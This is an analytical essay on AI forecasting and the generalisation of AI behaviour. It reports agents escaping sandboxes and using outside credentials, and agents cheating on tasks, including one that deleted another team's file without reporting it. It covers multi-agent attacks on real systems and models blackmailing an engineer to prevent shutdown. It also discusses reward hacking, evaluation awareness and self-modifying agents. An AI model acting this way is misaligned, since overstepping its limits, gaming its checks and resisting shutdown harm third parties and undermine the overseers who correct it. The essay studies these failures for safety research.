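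A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of score creates many of these jumps. For example, a grader might mark a ten-token answer correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently, then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
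|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Steady progress in the left column looks like a sudden leap in the right column. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

This explains the jumps, but they can still be harmful. A cyberattack works only if every step is right, so the right-hand column is the one that matters to an attacker. The explanation does help forecasters, who can measure success on single steps and use it to calculate when whole tasks will become possible.

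Later work supports both sides in part. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that models perform at chance on some tasks until their training loss drops below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and found that the jump in performance came earlier. They could sometimes use this to predict the jump in ordinary models that used up to four times as much computing power. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases.

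Researchers can forecast some sudden gains a short way ahead if they already know which ability to test. These forecasts cover a fourfold range in computing power, far smaller than the 10,000-fold range over which OpenAI predicted loss.

### How the forecasts turned out

Most people who forecast AI progress ignore the loss curves and instead extend benchmark trends or use their judgement. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

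| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
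| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Every forecast in the table was too low, and Todd had expected faster progress than most on both benchmarks. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

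Todd traces his forecasting errors to two mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, he forecast a rate halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also treated a rise in scores from 2 to 4 per cent as equivalent to one from 10 to 12, but when scores grow by a steady proportion, it is equivalent to one from 10 to 20. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

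Forecasts over shorter periods look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters said 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. They did worst on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are independent of these forecasters, admit that they also underestimated how fast AI would improve at cybersecurity, a dangerous ability.

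The older forecasting record is mixed. According to Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 expert survey about 32 milestones and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Forecasts can be right on average even if individual ones are badly off, so the average is of little help to engineers preparing for one particular ability.

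A forecaster who is often wrong can still be useful by giving a range that reflects their uncertainty, but few people do this. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it was.

Models improved surprisingly fast on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from November in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. A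 forecast of what a model can do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the software around the model, which users can change after release.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that harm comes when people deploy AI, so a gap between ability and use gives institutions time to adapt even if the ability arrives early. Todd's review gives this argument some support, because he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. The argument fails for abilities that can do damage without anyone adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor now put cyberattacks in that category, because agents can carry them out on their own.

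In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because both are close to the limit that chance imposes. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November 2026, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on standard questions. He notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that people who simply extended the trend had long expected this in 2026 or 2027. A clear and lasting AI lead would refute the prediction, but equality does not. The prediction matters for control, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is tractable partly because they expect AI to be little better than people who have AI to help them.

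### How far developers can correct behaviour

Developers who cannot foresee every fault can still look for faults, fix them and test again. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports one apparent success. Anthropic gave models tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files and networks an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

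A model can reach outside a sandbox without using anything it finds there. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test for this. Siren gives an agent a routine task and places something outside the sandbox that would help. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Taking 3.1 per cent as the rate of escape would therefore badly underestimate how often these models reach outside.

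O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried remedies that leave the model unchanged. They described the sandbox and its rules to the model, checked its actions before they ran, and gave it a way to report weaknesses. These measures reduced how often the model reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent, which would lower a rate of one third to a little over 1 per cent. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that plain engineering around a model can achieve a lot.

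Under the same temptation, the later model misbehaved about a thirteenth as often as the earlier one (3.1 per cent against 39 per cent). These rates don't measure how often the temptation arises. If one real task in 10,000 offered such an opening, there would be 39 incidents per million tasks with the earlier model and about 3 with the later one, and a thirteenfold growth in use would bring the number of incidents back to where it started. Anthropic also uses Siren to decide which behaviour to fix, which makes it a weaker check on whether the fix worked outside the test.

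Independent tests avoid part of that problem. The security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat when acting as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

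One of the most capable models cheated least, so high ability evidently does not require a high rate of cheating. Two Google models also differed widely, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 per cent. The tracker does not show which difference in training or design is responsible, so another developer could not simply copy it. An average can hide a concentrated fault, since an agent that cheated in a fifth of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent.

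Small tests leave wide margins of error too. The UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The observed rate was 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate for this setup could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent. Even if the model had taken no such actions in 43 runs, the true rate could still have been about 7 per cent.

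Some faults can get worse from one model to the next while others improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports better behaviour than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, but worse behaviour in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Developers who rely on correction therefore have to repeat every test on each new model, including those the previous model passed.

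### Late discoveries and doubtful tests

Developers can correct only the faults that someone finds. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts but missed a batch. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases from that search in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by August Anthropic had already built Mythos 5. If developers find each model's faults only after they have built the next model, their corrections will always be based on an outdated one.

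Defenders can answer that the process eventually worked. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This view requires institutions to revise their estimates after bad news, as Anthropic did. However, the search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so its thoroughness depends on a model from the same family as those under investigation. The continuity hypothesis has a similar weakness, because an agent that hid its actions well would not appear in the record.

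Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked such awareness to a real choice by the model in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5, but said little about how it changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected awareness as a limitation. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that external restrictions work whatever the agent believes about its situation. But someone has to judge how strong those restrictions must be, and an error of unknown size in the test results makes that harder. Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee in general.

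### What would settle the matter

The view makes claims about rates, so a public record could support or undermine it. Developers could publish a range for each important ability before they train a model. If each range had a 90 per cent chance of containing the result, and the forecasts were independent, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of six or more misses in twenty. It would be worse if the missed forecasts were all too low, because each would mean that an ability had arrived before its safeguards.

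Predictions about behaviour need the same treatment. A developer would state the rate of some fault in tests, predict its rate in real use, and let outsiders check the prediction over several generations of models. The delay between a fault and its discovery should also shrink, and the developer's own monitoring should find most faults before outsiders do. The rarest and worst failures are harder to measure directly. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks, testers need about three million independent runs without one. Developers already store hundreds of millions of transcripts, so that many runs is feasible, but the runs would have to resemble the situations in which the failure might occur.

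The record could also refute the view, most clearly if a system that had passed its tests caused serious harm while every promised control was in place and working. The Hugging Face break-in is not such a case, because OpenAI had left out known precautions. That defence is fair once, but using it after every incident would make the view impossible to refute. People who hold the view therefore need to say in advance which controls they consider sufficient for a given system, and companies would have to install them.

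## Does trained behaviour hold outside the training distribution?

Most of the evidence that a model behaves well comes from its training or from tests that resemble its training. An airline can rely on such evidence because its engines meet much the same conditions on every flight. A general system meets unfamiliar situations in ordinary use, so its developers need to know whether its trained behaviour carries over to those situations. Ordinary engineering has a good chance of being enough if the behaviour usually carries over. If it often doesn't, good test results give little assurance about the situations where an error would matter most.

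### Routes out of the training distribution

The simplest way for a system to leave its training distribution is to receive a new input, such as the vase in the buyer's house. For a language model, the whole way of working can be new. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the training meant to keep the Claude 4 models harmless consisted of conversations with users. When researchers had these models act as agents in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown.

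A system can also change the world it learned from. David Krueger and colleagues studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Suppose a news recommender is scored on how well it predicts what readers will click. It can raise its score by learning their tastes, or by narrowing their tastes until they are easy to predict. In toy experiments, whether a learner used the second strategy depended on details of the training method that a designer could easily overlook. A test on last year's readers would not reveal the problem, because the recommender had not yet changed their tastes.

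An agent with a broad assignment splits it into smaller tasks that no person wrote, and may hand some of them to other agents. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators randomly sampled 30 of the agents involved and found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Developers can choose the original assignment, but they cannot easily train on every task that agents derive from it.

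A model that becomes more skilful, through training or by changing itself, may start to misbehave in ways it couldn't before. If a model has never been able to escape from a sandbox, for example, its record of staying inside doesn't show whether it would escape if it could. In one test, Anthropic made the simulated security holes simple so that the result would depend on the model's willingness to exploit them rather than its skill.

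Finally, real use differs from a test even when the task is identical, because the model's actions affect real people. A model that can tell whether it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

### Why ability might carry over when aims do not

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities would at some point begin to generalise across many fields at once, but whatever had kept its aims acceptable until then would not generalise with them. He argued that feedback corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong aims. A system with a false belief about chemistry or computer networks makes predictions that fail, and those failures push it towards the truth. Nothing similar corrects a system with a slightly wrong aim, because it can pursue that aim with complete success. Soares also pointed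 to human evolution, which produced people intelligent enough to reach the Moon but whose desires no longer reliably lead them to reproduce.

Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that natural selection could adjust only genes and had almost no influence on what each person learned during a lifetime. Developers train an AI's behaviour directly, and can keep doing so as its ability grows. Other critics add that a language model learns about human values and chemistry from the same text, so as it understands the world better, it should also understand human wishes better. Judging whether an action is acceptable is also often easier than carrying it out, so a model might even learn to judge an action before it can perform it.

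These replies give good reason to expect that a capable model will know what people want, but it may not act on that knowledge. Soares's argument about feedback is strongest where developers can't recognise bad behaviour and train against it, because nobody anticipated the situation or because the work is too difficult for people to judge.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the second case formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if an agent would behave identically there whichever goal it pursued, but differently elsewhere. Suppose an agent labels pieces of code as sound or faulty and people grade the labels. Its goal could be to give the correct label or to give the label the grader would give. These labels match on simple code but differ when a fault is too subtle for the grader to notice, so no amount of extra training on simple code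 will favour one goal over the other. The paper proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, which depends on the goals the learning procedure tends to produce and can only be found by experiment.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that the agent still avoided the obstacles competently. Its ability had carried over, but it had learned an aim other than reaching the coin, one that earned the same reward during training.

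This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun score rewarded the right thing, unlike the score given to the robot that punctured its own dust bag. A second experiment, with keys and chests, produced the same kind of mistake. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When researchers reversed the proportions, agents still collected all the keys, although they could use only half of them.

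In the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when they moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels. This is encouraging, but the fix works only if designers think to move the coin.

Language models have an advantage over these agents because people can tell them to fetch the coin. However, two harmless mistakes suggest that a clear instruction narrows the range of aims a model might pursue without removing its habits. *Institutional AI* recounts a case in which DeepMind's language model Gopher learned to ask for the values of unknown quantities before working out an expression. Given an expression with no unknowns, it still asked a needless question. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in simple mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent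 always found the key and reached the goal. When the experimenters removed the door, the now-useless key still influenced the agent's behaviour.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a stranger form of generalisation, which they called emergent misalignment. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, including the answer that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would sabotage a user, rather than a habit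 of writing bad code.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. In coding environments that Anthropic used for real training, their models learned to hack rewards, which means earning high scores in ways the designers did not intend. The models went on to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chats restored good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when the models worked as agents. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, or telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting, so that it did not learn to see itself as a cheat.

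The result has been difficult to reproduce in full. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports some emergent misalignment, but notes that outsiders cannot be sure how general the finding is because they lack Claude's weights and the details of Anthropic's training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* reports models that learned to hack without becoming broadly misaligned. Cheating in training is therefore a risk factor whose effect varies with the model and the training method.

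In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested that risk in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulated security exercises, the trained model attacked outside companies' systems even after describing them as real, and it tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in evaluations with no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it wanted to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the task at hand.

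In these experiments, aims generalised very well, from code to conversation and from small cheats to large ones, which doesn't fit the picture of aims that simply fail to generalise. The results support the critics of the sharp left turn on one point, since ability and aims did carry over together, but this is little reassurance if the wrong aim carries over.

### Good behaviour can carry over too

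If narrow training can give a model a generally bad character, it might also be able to give it a good one. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with three scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, although the assistant behaved the same way in both versions. In a third set of examples, which looked nothing like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This set worked as well as the best of the others with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its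 behaviour.

Training directly on the test was inefficient, and it also improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's test score much more than its overall behaviour. The model's blackmail rate on the test fell to near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model originally misbehaved because, in situations its safety training did not cover, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes plenty of science fiction about treacherous machines. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that developers can deliberately improve behaviour outside the training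 distribution, but all of it comes from scenarios that the developers had thought to write.

### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 are useful because nobody designed them to test the models' aims. There are three competing explanations: the models may have met a situation unlike their training, they may have been given tasks or rewards that specified the wrong goal, or they may have seen the risk of harm and gone ahead anyway.

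METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Hugging Face break-in. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release.

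Poor specification explains how the trouble started. The designers of the security test estimate that agents cannot break into 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs in the required way. The agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the test was scored. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a dishonest answer. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have passed with answers they already had.

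But the instructions clearly told each agent to use one specific weakness and nothing else, and many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This recklessness was nearly universal. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did so. One agent did refuse to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under a pretext. So the models had learned some restraint, but it rarely changed what they did.

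Distribution shift is the weakest of the three explanations here. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, so part of the behaviour arose inside the training distribution and carried over. One OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. Still, few developers would have trained a model for days of work among hundreds of other agents, and that setting surely made the attack larger.

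METR could not settle the matter because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and its staff could not run the main model. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable agents with the same disposition might form networks that keep operating outside their developer's systems and are hard to contain.

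### Claude models and the supposed simulation

Anthropic's four incidents look at first like pure distribution shift. The company told its models that they were in a simulated exercise without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected them to the real internet. Models do much of their training on imitation websites. In about 0.025 per cent of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that the site was fake, which was true. A rule such as "this is only a simulation, so it doesn't matter" would have done no damage until the model applied it to a real system.

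Anthropic initially gave roughly this explanation, but withdrew part of it in September after closer study. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly interpreted the evidence this way in about 1 per cent of its steps.

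The company then reran the model from a point just before it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said the internet was real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from following the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of reruns. A mistaken belief cannot be the main cause if correcting it hardly changes the behaviour. For this model, recklessness fits the results best, along with what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue.

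The model's own activity made the problem worse by helping to create the situation in which the model misbehaved, as a recommender does when it changes its readers. A reminder to stay within the permitted systems prevented the misbehaviour 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent when three steps came in between. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, so by the end the model was reading mostly its own earlier work.

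The other cases have different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched. Nobody had told it which systems were in scope, and when Anthropic added hints that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead far less often. Poor specification explains most of this behaviour, though a careful agent would have checked. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, which also suggests a problem with the design of the exercise. An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped once it discovered its mistake. This case comes closest to an honest error under distribution shift, but when Anthropic reran the model from the moment of discovery, it stopped only about one time in 18.

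A training decision probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic had built a few training environments in which the task was impossible and only giving up earned a reward. It trained one version of the model with these environments and one without, and released the one without, partly because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, a grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A version that received more training of this kind averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. The fault was thus a gap in training that developers could have closed, as defenders of ordinary engineering would expect, but they saw how much it mattered only after the damage was done.

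Several of these cases involve impossible tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes another. AISI had misconfigured a security test so that nobody could solve it, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's systems.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

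p = 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. With 300 such trials, for example, the bound is 1 in 100.

Independent trials are harder to produce than a large number of trials. A developer might produce the three million trials needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 by writing 3,000 scenarios and varying each one a thousand times. If the variants of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is about 1 in 1,000.

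The bound also applies only to the distribution the trials came from. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal behaviour as bad as Mythos 5's, because none included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. When the company built such an exercise, the model did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. Anthropic also tried ordinary coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

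| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempted escape in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 did comparatively well in the first setting and worst of all in the second. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in the coding tasks but caused severe harm in a third of the security exercises. Anthropic cautions that the absolute rates are probably too high because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The mismatch between the columns is still informative, since both tests examine whether a model will cross a boundary to finish a task.

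A rare situation missing from the trials can push the real failure rate above the bound they established, however many trials are run. Suppose that three million trials have established a bound of one failure in a million, but that one real task in 10,000 resembles the security exercise and the model behaves as Opus 5 did. Those tasks alone would produce 31 severe failures per million, and another three million of the original trials would not reveal them.

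### Models that recognise tests

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time. If only the 20 per cent of trials that a model fails to identify are good evidence about real use, then only 600,000 of three million clean trials count, and the bound weakens from one in a million to one in 200,000.

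That may be too harsh, because a model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. But testers can't easily tell which trials to discount, because Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The previous model recognised tests less often, at a rate of 72 per cent, but disclosed its awareness more often, at 11 per cent.

There is some direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), where Hobbhahn works, warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless in a test and act differently after release. A model with no long-term plan could produce the same result. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that forms an idea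 of its grader and does what it expects the grader to reward. Such a model would behave well in most safety tests because they reward good behaviour, but badly wherever it expected to be graded only on its final answer.

In the security exercises the effect was the opposite. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their rates of about 30 per cent might overstate what they would do to real people. Testers can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin to every result, because they don't always know whether it makes a model look better or worse. Mythos 5's behaviour is a reason not to assume that a model that calls its surroundings fake would behave better if it thought they were real.

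### Findings that would settle the question

The most useful advance would be a way to predict how a system's aims will generalise before observing it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a small version of this problem. Researchers train agents to seek one object, or first one and then another, then place them in new environments with two objects and record which they choose. They try to predict these choices from the agents' training history and behaviour in familiar settings. If such a method worked for language models, including in situations its inventors had not seen, developers would no longer have to test every situation separately.

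Testing Soares's claim would require a different experiment, in which developers hold safety training fixed, raise a model's ability sharply, and measure its conduct in settings that neither kind of training covered. Soares would expect conduct to break down as ability spread, whereas his critics would expect it to hold or improve. The existing evidence is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later training on other tasks. On Anthropic's scale for biased reasoning, the average rose from about 2.4 for Mythos Preview to 4.0 for Mythos 5, then fell to 1.6 for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the most capable of the models it compared. Conduct doesn't seem to decline steadily with ability here, but the training also changed each time, so these scores can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of training.

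Developers could get better evidence from the incidents by tracing them back to training. OpenAI could train a model like its prototype with the impossible tasks removed, or with a reward for reporting that a task is impossible, and see whether the agents still joined in. If they did not, the main cause would be poor specification, which would be a fairly ordinary problem to fix. If they still did, the disposition would have a source that nobody has yet identified.

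## Do safeguards survive when a system changes itself?

Even if a system's situation stays the same, self-improvement can weaken its safeguards. These include trained habits, such as refusing dangerous requests, and checks written into code, such as asking for permission before acting. Researchers have measured changes in both kinds in small self-changing agents. Most of these experiments found that safeguards weakened, and a few found repairs that worked.

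### What can change, and who approves it

Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. The first uses it once and keeps no record. The second saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it in later work, and a model trained on that work may learn to do the same. Only the second agent's workaround can spread, so how much a change matters depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone or anything can reject it.

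| What changes | How long the change lasts | What usually approves it in the systems studied |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Until someone, or the agent, rewrites the file | The agent itself |
| Memory | As long as the entry stays in storage | The agent itself |
| Tools and skills | In every later task that uses them | The agent itself |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | In every copy of the new model | A training procedure that people started |
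| Surrounding code | In the new version and its descendants | A benchmark score |
| The improvement procedure | In the way the system makes later changes | A benchmark score, under selection rules that people fixed |

The first three kinds of change are the easiest to make and get the least checking. In Sheth and colleagues' example of the deleted inbox, nobody had approved the memory change that removed the OpenClaw agent's safety instruction. In another anecdote, an OpenClaw agent altered its own configuration file. Such anecdotes are weak evidence about self-modification because they lack a comparison with an unmodified copy of the agent, which experiments can provide.

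### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would accept a change to itself only after proving the change beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test score. Their system works as follows:

1. An archive starts with a single coding agent. The agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and code that lets the model run commands and edit files.
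2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent keeps some chance.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a feature it lacks, and writes that feature into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the more promising agents go on to longer tests.

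The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because a change that lowers performance at first may make a later improvement possible. Scores fell twice along the best agent's line of descent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. When the original agent made all the changes instead, progress soon tapered off, so the later agents had become better at improving agents as well as solving tasks. Their new features included editing part of a file instead of overwriting it, and making several attempts before choosing the best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had taken no part in the run, solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5 per cent with the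 evolved code.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with time limits, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents. The researchers found no sign of harmful behaviour. That is mildly reassuring, but the score measured only programming ability, so an agent that had become less safe would have kept its place in the archive.

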